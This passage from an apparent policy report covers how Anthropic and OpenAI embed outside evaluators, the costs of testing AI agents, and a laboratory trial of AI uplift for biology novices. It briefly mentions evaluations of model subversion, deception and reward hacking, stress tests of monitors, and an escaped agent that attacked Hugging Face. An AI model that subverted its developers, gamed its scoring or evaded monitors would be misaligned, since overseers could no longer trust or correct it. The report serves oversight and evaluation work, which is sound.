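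Anthropic withholds architecture details because METR's staff may also work with Anthropic's competitors. It says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal check, when a risk question depends on them. The six METR staff also work apart from the rest of METR, so that even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see what they are doing. Anthropic encourages its own staff to share information with them as they would with a fellow employee working on alignment risks.

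Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio is starting in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says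 it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI followed on 16 November, the week California sued it over the summer's incidents. It named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing their access as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

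Apollo has the largest job. It will check four of OpenAI's claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developers' intentions. OpenAI claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI's staff could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will check these claims in two stages, starting with what training rewarded.

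Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Goodfire, which builds tools for reading a model's internals, will monitor and debug training runs.

METR's agreement was less settled. OpenAI planned two assessments with it. In the first, METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). METR could sample checkpoints from the run, read records of what the model did, and set its own priorities within agreed limits. The second, which the two sides had agreed on only in a preliminary way, would test OpenAI's monitors, following a stress test METR had recently carried out. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.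 Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

Three of the agreements are specific enough to compare.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve person by person |
| Duration | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
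| Models and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Agreed models and checkpoints, with relevant code, data, training results and reasoning traces | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected alignment tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever is infeasible to share, a security risk or valuable intellectual property | OpenAI decides on each further request |
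| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Equipment, premises and compute | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | A place inside OpenAI, with tools and compute | Devices, temporary workspace and compute, at OpenAI's expense |
| Redaction and publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
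| Protection of secrets afterwards | The team works apart from METR's other Anthropic projects | OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods | OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods |

The details for Apollo come partly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and those for Transluce from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Embedding largely removes the rate-limit bottleneck, since Apollo and Transluce will run their experiments on OpenAI's compute. The evaluators also have more time. If all six of Apollo's people work full time for four months, they will put in about 500 working days, nearly 30 times the effort of the summer investigation. Transluce's six weeks give each person 30 weekdays, some of them over Christmas and New Year.

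### Who controls what the public reads

In the week of Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters the sticking point was that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky its model is. Another said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

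The resulting terms are better than earlier ones. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors had to submit their work for written approval. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its new agreement replaces approval with redaction and adds rights it calls "meta-transparency". Apollo can publicly explain the conditions it worked under and how redactions weaken the evidence for its conclusions, and its reports will include the questions it couldn't assess. Transluce will likewise list every piece of access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

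OpenAI may still redact the evidence behind a finding and leave the finding in place. Readers would then see Apollo's conclusion and a note that something is missing, but they could not check the conclusion.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI doesn't confirm it and the logs fall outside the agreed scope, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to attest and that this limits its conclusions, but the public might learn little about the monitor.

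A reasonable argument for the rule is that a remark over lunch may be wrong, and that publishing a rumour would make staff less willing to talk. But for GPT-5, OpenAI's attestations gave METR facts it would otherwise have lacked. Here, attestations also determine which facts Apollo may pass on.

Transluce faces a stricter restriction, since it will test at least one internal-only model but may not publish anything about it. Several evaluators wanted inside access because models can do harm before release, so this keeps the stage that matters most to them out of public view. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access or redactions there. This lets it bypass OpenAI's management, but the committee is still within OpenAI.

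At Anthropic, the freedom to publish depends on the tier. METR had worked with the company for a long time before Anthropic gave up its veto. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic had supplied an unredacted copy. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Both times, METR said it would publish an updated review if changes to Anthropic's public version affected its opinion. By October, Anthropic had evidence of how METR handled secrets and wrote about them.

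A new firm has given Anthropic no such evidence, so the company can reasonably be cautious with it. But the approval rule affects a newcomer more than it would METR. If Anthropic blocked one of METR's reports, funders and other developers could still judge METR by years of published work. A new evaluator's first report may be the only proof of its ability, and Anthropic can block it. Even with an outside grant, the evaluator has a motive to write something Anthropic will approve, because Anthropic decides whether to promote it to a higher tier.

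SecureBio is in the lowest tier even though it is an established evaluator and had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic may have placed it there because its present task is narrow, or because Anthropic wants to see more of its work first. Either way, a good reputation did not by itself get SecureBio the right to publish freely.

### Do OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge?

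Most critics say OpenAI's outside assessors don't have the access that employees have. Transluce, one of the assessors, wrote that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". If an employee whom OpenAI has not cleared approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

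This last rule is probably the most serious restriction. Employees worried about safety are useful to evaluators because they can raise concerns the company may have chosen not to mention. Many would keep quiet if the company were part of the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that they have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally.

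Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, went further and argued that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI the final say on so much of what assessors examine. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it and the partners are credible, but he thought it fell short of the September commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its duties under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He read this as a retreat to the weaker promise, but hoped he was wrong and that OpenAI would use the pilot as a step towards the pledge. At the end of November, he wrote that OpenAI had since released data he considered an excellent sign.

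OpenAI's main defence is that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time" and to help establish best practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The lack of a binding standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less access than Anthropic. By November the forum's five conditions had been public for two months, and METR had published its own proposal. Anthropic had also pointed to the lack of a standard in September, yet it gave METR access close to an employee's a month before November. A better defence is that OpenAI took on four organisations at once, each for a different question, whereas Anthropic gave the deepest access to one. The forum asked for both several evaluators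 and privileged access, and so far neither company has provided both. OpenAI has promised to go deeper, and at least one concrete plan supports this, as Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give an evaluator whatever it asks for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and that the developer share that reason. In OpenAI's pilot with Transluce, by contrast, Transluce makes requests and OpenAI decides whether to grant them. Under the recommended rule, OpenAI would have to grant requests that were merely inconvenient.

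The paper also goes beyond the current agreements by calling for continuous assessment, a detailed public report at least every quarter, a named senior employee who must respond to the findings, and a way to take the worst cases to a government body. Models and safeguards change quickly, so the findings of a six-week review may be out of date within months. The case for continuous assessment rests on reasoning and on practice in other industries, because there had been only two short trials of embedding evaluators.

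### Who got in

Anthropic and OpenAI made seven arrangements with six organisations.

| Organisation | Chosen by | What it had done before | Task now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic and OpenAI | Pre-release tests for both since 2023; embedded pilot at Anthropic; six days at OpenAI | Anthropic's overall risks; OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitors |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Tests for scheming on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta since 2024 | Whether OpenAI's models subvert control |
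| SecureBio | Anthropic | Biology tests on OpenAI's models; pilot review of an Anthropic risk report | One chapter of Anthropic's August risk report |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Helping businesses and governments use AI | Testing models and safeguards |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Public research on model behaviour and investigations of incidents | Reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Tools for reading models' internals | Monitoring and debugging training |

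METR, Apollo and SecureBio were already established evaluators. METR records that it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, three weeks before its team's access was announced. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 pre-release engagements from August 2024 to July 2026, 12 of them on OpenAI's models. In one of the others, on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment. Apollo and OpenAI had also done joint research, including a stress test of a training method that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming. Apollo had been examining scheming from outside OpenAI for two years when the company chose it to do so from inside.

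Accenture, Transluce and Goodfire are additions. OpenAI's 2025 account of outside testing listed METR, Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio as assessors, but none of these three. Transluce's inclusion shows that embedding was not limited to old partners. Past access also did not always lead to a place. A researcher from Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI in the summer, but OpenAI did not include Redwood among the four in November. Whether Redwood wanted a place isn't public.

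But the newcomers add little to the number of organisations that can test whether a strong model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. Transluce will look at tests for deception. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Faculty comes closest to this kind of testing, since it will attack models and their safeguards. SecureBio specialises in biological danger, but its embedded task is to review a chapter that Anthropic wrote. Embedding has mostly increased outside scrutiny of alignment and of how companies run their own agents, which outsiders could hardly see before.

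These placements may even leave less room for ordinary testing. METR now has six people working separately from its other Anthropic projects and two assessments planned at OpenAI, on top of its pre-release work. It already struggles to hire enough researchers. If the same few people must do all of this, each embedded team takes researchers away from other tests, and a wider pool of evaluators would help more than further access for METR.

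Funding affected which evaluators could take up the places. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, so it has to cover salaries from other income. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. A nonprofit with independent grants could meet that requirement, but a small firm that relied on Anthropic's fees would not. Grants can therefore make an evaluator eligible, but they did not prompt either company to admit evaluators. Both companies made their pledges after the summer's incidents and chose whom to invite.

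Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which may be the next outside evaluator it chooses. Hugging Face knows what an escaped agent can do because one from OpenAI attacked it, but it has not been one of the developers' regular testers. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If Anthropic starts Hugging Face on the same terms as SecureBio, Hugging Face will need Anthropic's approval for the first thing it writes about Claude.

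## The running cost of tests on AI agents

Evaluators outside a company usually have to find their own computing, unlike the teams placed inside OpenAI, and they need far more of it now that developers have turned chatbots into agents. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, while a chatbot answers a question once. Several of the abilities that worry evaluators most, such as breaking into a network or doing AI research without supervision, only show up over a long series of steps, so a question-and-answer test can't measure them.

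Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. The computing bill for a test is therefore roughly

$$\text{cost} = \text{tasks} \times \text{attempts per task} \times \text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{price per token}.$$

An agent uses many tokens per attempt because the model usually rereads the record of its work at every step. If each step adds $d$ tokens to the record, a run of $n$ steps makes the model read

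$$d + 2d + \dots + nd = d\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. At 2,000 tokens a step, a run of 10 steps takes 110,000 tokens and a run of 100 steps takes 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. Real bills grow more slowly, because a good scaffold trims the record and developers give a discount on text the model has already processed. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the price of such text at about a tenth of the usual rate.

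Testing agents also takes more attempts, because the same agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the company's site, cites a customer-service benchmark on which a 60% success rate fell to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times out of eight. In a test for danger, a single success may be what matters. If a model can do a task one time in three, one attempt misses the ability 67% of the time, while eight attempts miss it 4% of the time.

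The formula leaves out labor costs. Evaluators want to know how long a skilled person takes to do the same task, and they need staff to read the run records and catch cheating.

### What published tests have cost

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts used about 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, an average of about 115,000 tokens and $1.84 per attempt. None of the benchmarks tests for severe harm, but the group published its costs, which evaluators rarely do.

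Costs varied widely around the average. One evaluation cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, in which agents operate websites. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. GPT-5 with one scaffold solved 42% of the web tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another solved 40% for $1,577. The group also paid for results from one scaffold that it then had to discard, because the scaffold's prompts contained examples from the test.

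Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts per task would raise the $40,000 cost to roughly $320,000. Benchmarks closer to real research cost more per model. PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 to run once with one agent. OpenAI built a reduced version because many groups couldn't afford the full one.

The best recent example comes from mathematics. On 1 September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI released a set of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. As Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes, each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and has to write a proof that a computer can check. One pass can therefore cost at most

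$$68 \times \$300 = \$20{,}400$$

per model. The table sets larger plans against $500,000, the size of the grant that Founders Pledge described for FAR.AI.

| Test plan | Maximum bill | Share of a $500,000 grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, one attempt per problem | $20,400 | 4% |
| Five models, one attempt | $102,000 | 20% |
| Five models, three attempts | $306,000 | 61% |
| Five models, eight attempts | $816,000 | 163% |

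The smallest grant in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, about $200,000, would pay for nine passes on one model and nothing else. For METR, with about $71 million in new commitments, even the last row would be a minor expense. The cost is therefore a major barrier for a university group or a new organisation, but one that a grant can remove.

Epoch AI ran five models in this way. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. The other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied the agent's setup. Astra solved three more problems, but each solution cost between $363 and $1,384, which is over the benchmark's $300 budget.

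Those extra attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000. Going by the costs Epoch AI lists, all the successful attempts cost at most about $5,400. Nearly all of the rest was spent on failed attempts, including 172 at the 63 problems that Astra never solved. A successful attempt stops when the model finds the answer, while a failed one usually runs until it has used up its budget.

If a model can do something, an evaluator can show it cheaply, but showing that it probably can't takes many long, unsuccessful runs. This asymmetry matters more for dangerous capabilities than for mathematics, because a tester with a small budget will stop early and report a reassuring result, while attackers with more money might keep going. According to Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute has run agents for millions of steps to study how extra inference compute affects performance, but few outside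 groups could pay for that.

### Do falling prices solve the problem?

The cost of running the best available model has risen even as tokens have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues compared prices from April 2024 to November 2025 on three benchmarks, covering hard science questions, competition mathematics problems and real software bugs. The price of reaching a given score fell by about 5 to 10 times a year, while the cost of running the best model available rose by 3 to 18 times a year.

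The best score can become more expensive to reach even as the price of inference falls. For example, if the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much inference, the cost of the best score rises tenfold. Newer models write much longer chains of reasoning, and the strongest ones tend to be larger.

The range of 3 to 18 is wide because only five to seven models per benchmark held the record during the period, and two of the three benchmarks consist of questions rather than long tasks. The average cost of running the software benchmark across all models stayed roughly constant. Gundlach and colleagues left out newer agent benchmarks, which they describe as "becoming prohibitively expensive", so their figures may understate the rise for agents.

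Which trend matters depends on what the evaluator is testing. If the best model showed a dangerous capability in tests a year ago, it is now cheap to check whether small models have it too. But an evaluator deciding whether this month's strongest model has crossed a threshold has to run that model and pay the rising price.

Testing on fewer tasks also saves money, but much less for agents than for benchmarks of simple questions. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing for simple-question benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order. The best reduction so far for agents is a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. This works for ranking models, but it removes the hardest tasks, and an evaluator looking for danger mostly wants to know whether a new model can do those.

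A tester can also try cheaper settings. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting a model to reason for longer did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But testers don't know beforehand when longer reasoning will help, and those who skip the more expensive setting may miss the model's best performance.

### Too few long tasks

Evaluators need tasks that are hard enough to be worth running, however much computing they can buy. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test behind its time-horizon estimates from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. Understanding AI reports that one task, which takes a programmer about eight hours, involves writing custom code for graphics chips to handle trade executions without losing any of the original functions.

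METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called the larger set "now nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do almost everything in it. In May METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. In June it had too few hard tasks when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other testers have the same problem. Axios reports that Cisco built its own test for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them, and that Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, spoke of "a crisis in benchmarking".

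The cost of creating longer tasks is mostly wages, and timing people on them may cost more than writing them. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, has them attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task.

If a task takes a person a month, or 160 hours, one human attempt costs $16,000 at a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, and three cost $48,000. Redwood Research has published an estimate that current models complete tasks at their time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. If the same ratio held here, six attempts by a model would cost $2,880, about a seventeenth of the cost of the three human attempts. Timing people on twenty such tasks would cost $960,000 in wages before any model was tested. A large grant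 would cover this, and the evaluator could reuse the timings for every later model.

The timings also have known weaknesses. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* objects that METR let people abandon tasks when they were making no progress, stopped most of them at about eight hours, and averaged only the successful runs, which would tend to make hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because a contractor knows much less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. Both effects are plausible, and it is hard to tell which is larger. The underestimate will get worse with longer tasks unless METR pays people to keep going for weeks.

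New tasks also go out of date. METR's estimates since 2023 show time horizons doubling about every 131 days. At that rate, a set of tasks four times as long as the best model's horizon would be out of date in less than nine months. The Erdős set is losing value as its problems are solved. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Future models may learn the published proofs in training, so Epoch AI will have to leave those problems out when it compares such models.

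METR paid for and helped build MirrorCode, a project with Epoch AI. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) presents early results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. METR has also tried measuring in dollars instead of hours. The Decoder reports that METR uses a public contest to train a small language model faster, and compares how much improvement people and agents get for the same money, counting wages, model costs and computing for experiments. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. A contest like this has no fixed answer key, so a stronger model can keep improving its result instead of reaching 100%.

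Anyone can, without a developer's approval, write a long task and check its difficulty on models already on sale, so this work is one of the better uses of a grant to a new organisation.

### When the connection sets the pace

An evaluator can take a public model's bill to a funder, but the developer sets the rate limit on an unreleased one, and several testers may have to share it. If the limit binds, then

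$$\text{minimum time} = \frac{\text{total tokens}}{\text{rate limit}}.$$

Suppose an evaluator wants to run 228 tasks six times each, as METR's method would require, and an average attempt uses 5 million tokens. That makes 6.84 billion tokens. At an invented price of $5 per million, the bill is $34,200, which any of the grants above would cover. The time depends entirely on the connection. (The token counts and limits here are illustrative, since developers rarely publish the limits they set for testers.)

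| Connection | Minimum time for 6.84 billion tokens |
| --- | --- |
| 200,000 tokens a minute, shared equally by three testers | 71 days |
| 200,000 tokens a minute, one tester | 24 days |
| 1 million tokens a minute | 4.75 days |
| 4.75 million tokens a minute | 1 day |

At 200,000 tokens a minute, an evaluator with four days of access could complete about 17% of the test, or one attempt at each task instead of six. Tripling its grant would not allow any more attempts. Someone testing a public model at the same rate could keep running the test past four days, but the developer decides when access to an unreleased model ends.

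Even with an unlimited connection, the test would take time, because an agent has to take its steps one after another. Astra took 15 and 16 hours for the two proofs in Epoch AI's benchmark run, and a failed attempt could last 72 hours.

It is less certain how often the rate limit is what holds testers back. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day. If each run used 5 million tokens, that would require about 3.5 million tokens a minute, so METR must either get fast connections or use much shorter runs. In practice the whole process takes METR at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. For an unreleased model, METR also has to set up access controls and work out how an unfamiliar connection behaves.

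METR's list of models without a time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, all of them publicly available. METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity. Even an established evaluator with plenty of money and free tokens can't keep up with public models. More staff would help, if METR could hire them.

Epoch AI's work on Astra also shows that a developer can supply plenty of tokens when it wants to. Epoch AI used more than $220,000 worth of computing, at OpenAI's standard prices, on a pre-release version. But a developer has good reason to want a high score on unsolved mathematics, and much less reason to hurry a test that might show its model can help with an attack.

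### Credits, shared results and public computing

Developers often give evaluators free use of their models. OpenAI gave credits for testing its models to Kapoor and colleagues, who also had grants from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, and METR gets free tokens too. Credits can cut the price per token to zero, which helps small groups, but they don't raise the rate limit. When evaluators test an unreleased model, the developer could often help them more by raising that limit than by waiving the price.

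Credits also make an evaluator dependent on the company under test. For public models, a funder can remove that dependence fairly cheaply. Open Philanthropy's smallest grant would pay for the whole $40,000 leaderboard five times.

Shared public computing, such as a national or university cluster, would help most with tests that need a lot of graphics chips. One pass of MLE-Bench, OpenAI's set of 75 machine-learning competitions, takes 1,800 hours of chip time. Hugging Face estimates that this costs about $2,700 out of a total of roughly $5,500, so a public cluster could cover about half. For PaperBench, the chips cost about $360 out of $9,500, and most of the rest goes to the model's developer for tokens. A public cluster can host an open-weight model, but it cannot run a closed one unless the developer hands over the parameters.

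Free software has probably lowered the barrier for newcomers more than public hardware has. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single benchmark could take a week before they built their system, whose code they have published. Setup now takes hours, and the system spreads runs over hundreds of rented machines, so a test that would last weeks finishes within hours. METR dropped its own testing software in favour of Inspect, the British institute's free package, and has released Hawk, a tool for running Inspect tests on a large scale. A new organisation can start with much the same software as METR, though Hawk will not give it a faster connection.

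The Hugging Face article proposes that evaluators also share their results. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may all pay to run the same model on the same benchmark and publish only a final score. If they published the full records in a common format, the next group could spend its money on new questions. The article estimates that using each expensive run twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined.

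This would work well for public models and harmless tasks. But METR keeps some of its tasks private and, when it tests open models, looks for hosting companies that won't retain its data. OpenAI's confidentiality terms would also stop evaluators from sharing records of its unreleased models without approval.

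## Biology: a laboratory trial and a restricted virology test

Evaluators who test for biological danger may have to keep their questions secret as well as their results, because a good question about handling viruses can give useful information to someone who would misuse it. They also need to know what people can do with a model's answers. A model may describe an experiment correctly and still be of little use to a beginner whose cells keep dying. To measure how much a model helps, researchers run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

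*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial yet of LLM assistance for novices in a physical laboratory. Most of the few earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten or fewer participants. Most of the 2026 paper's team works at Active Site, a research nonprofit. One of its two senior authors, Luca Righetti of METR, has criticized existing tests.

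### Eight weeks with 153 novices

The trial began on 26 June 2025. The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use only the internet, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Firewalls blocked the internet group's access to AI tools. They also blocked email and chat, so nobody could ask a friend for help.

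Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included unnecessary items. They could try as often as they liked, and the scientists who checked their samples did not know which group had produced them.

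The team's preregistered main measure was the share of each group that completed all three middle tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
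| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three middle tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed the three middle tasks, four with AI and five without, so the groups differ by one person. The best evidence for an effect comes from the cell-growing task. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. But the team made several such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so one of them could have been significant by chance.

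Because there were so few successes to compare, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI making novices anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. The team put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. AI users also got further when they failed, and a larger share of AI users than of other novices completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked.

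The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the middle tasks. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The constants come from the trial's one-sided 5% significance test and its target of a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. With the expected rates, the formula gives 72, and the team aimed for 75. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. If AI had doubled that rate to 13.2%, the formula gives about 350 people in each group, or 700 in total. So the trial makes a very large effect unlikely but could easily have missed a doubling.

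Hong and colleagues offer reasons why novices got so little from models that had done very well on written biology tests. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often proposed incorrect sequences and materials. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

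Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed people who had only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. This is compatible with the laboratory trial's result if AI models supply knowledge but not manual skill. But the tasks also differed in length and difficulty, so manual skill may not be the whole explanation.

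Before they saw the trial's results, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the middle tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged on a much narrower range once they had seen the results and each other's predictions. They also thought that if a later trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

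### What the trial needed

| Need | How the team met it | Who could refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | An equipped laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels of protection | Landlords and suppliers |
| Ethics approval | Advarra, an outside review board, approved the protocol and every amendment | The review board |
| Biosafety approval | A biosafety committee approved them too | The committee |
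| Supervision | Trained safety officers were present throughout | Staff whom the team could hire |
| Recruits | 153 people on hourly pay, with a bonus for completing the trial | The participants |
| AI models | Commercial models with their safety classifiers off | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Permission to publish | A board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks and agreed | The board |
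| Money | About $1.9 million, with grants from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | The funders |

The cost figure comes from Righetti's post for METR (2026) and works out to about $12,400 per participant. A single grant from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call could have covered the trial. By comparison, Righetti puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a set of written biology problems, at $2.9 million. Most of the trial's costs were fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. Even if the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 700 would cost less than $9 million.

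Righetti thinks the main barrier to running more trials is talent, especially people who are very good at operations. Four people worked on this trial full time for over a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting the approvals and finding the recruits. Having done this once, Active Site could presumably run a second trial faster than a newcomer with the same grant.

The approvals depended partly on the tasks being safe. Participants produced a virus that does not cause disease and cannot reproduce by itself. The tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials, so completing them all would not have produced anything dangerous. The team also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do.

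These choices limit what the trial can show. Active Site notes that the virus is generally simpler to make than influenza. If few novices can make the easier virus in eight weeks, fewer could probably make a harder one in the same time. But the trial can't show how large AI's effect would be on harder work or on people with training. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much more difficult to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

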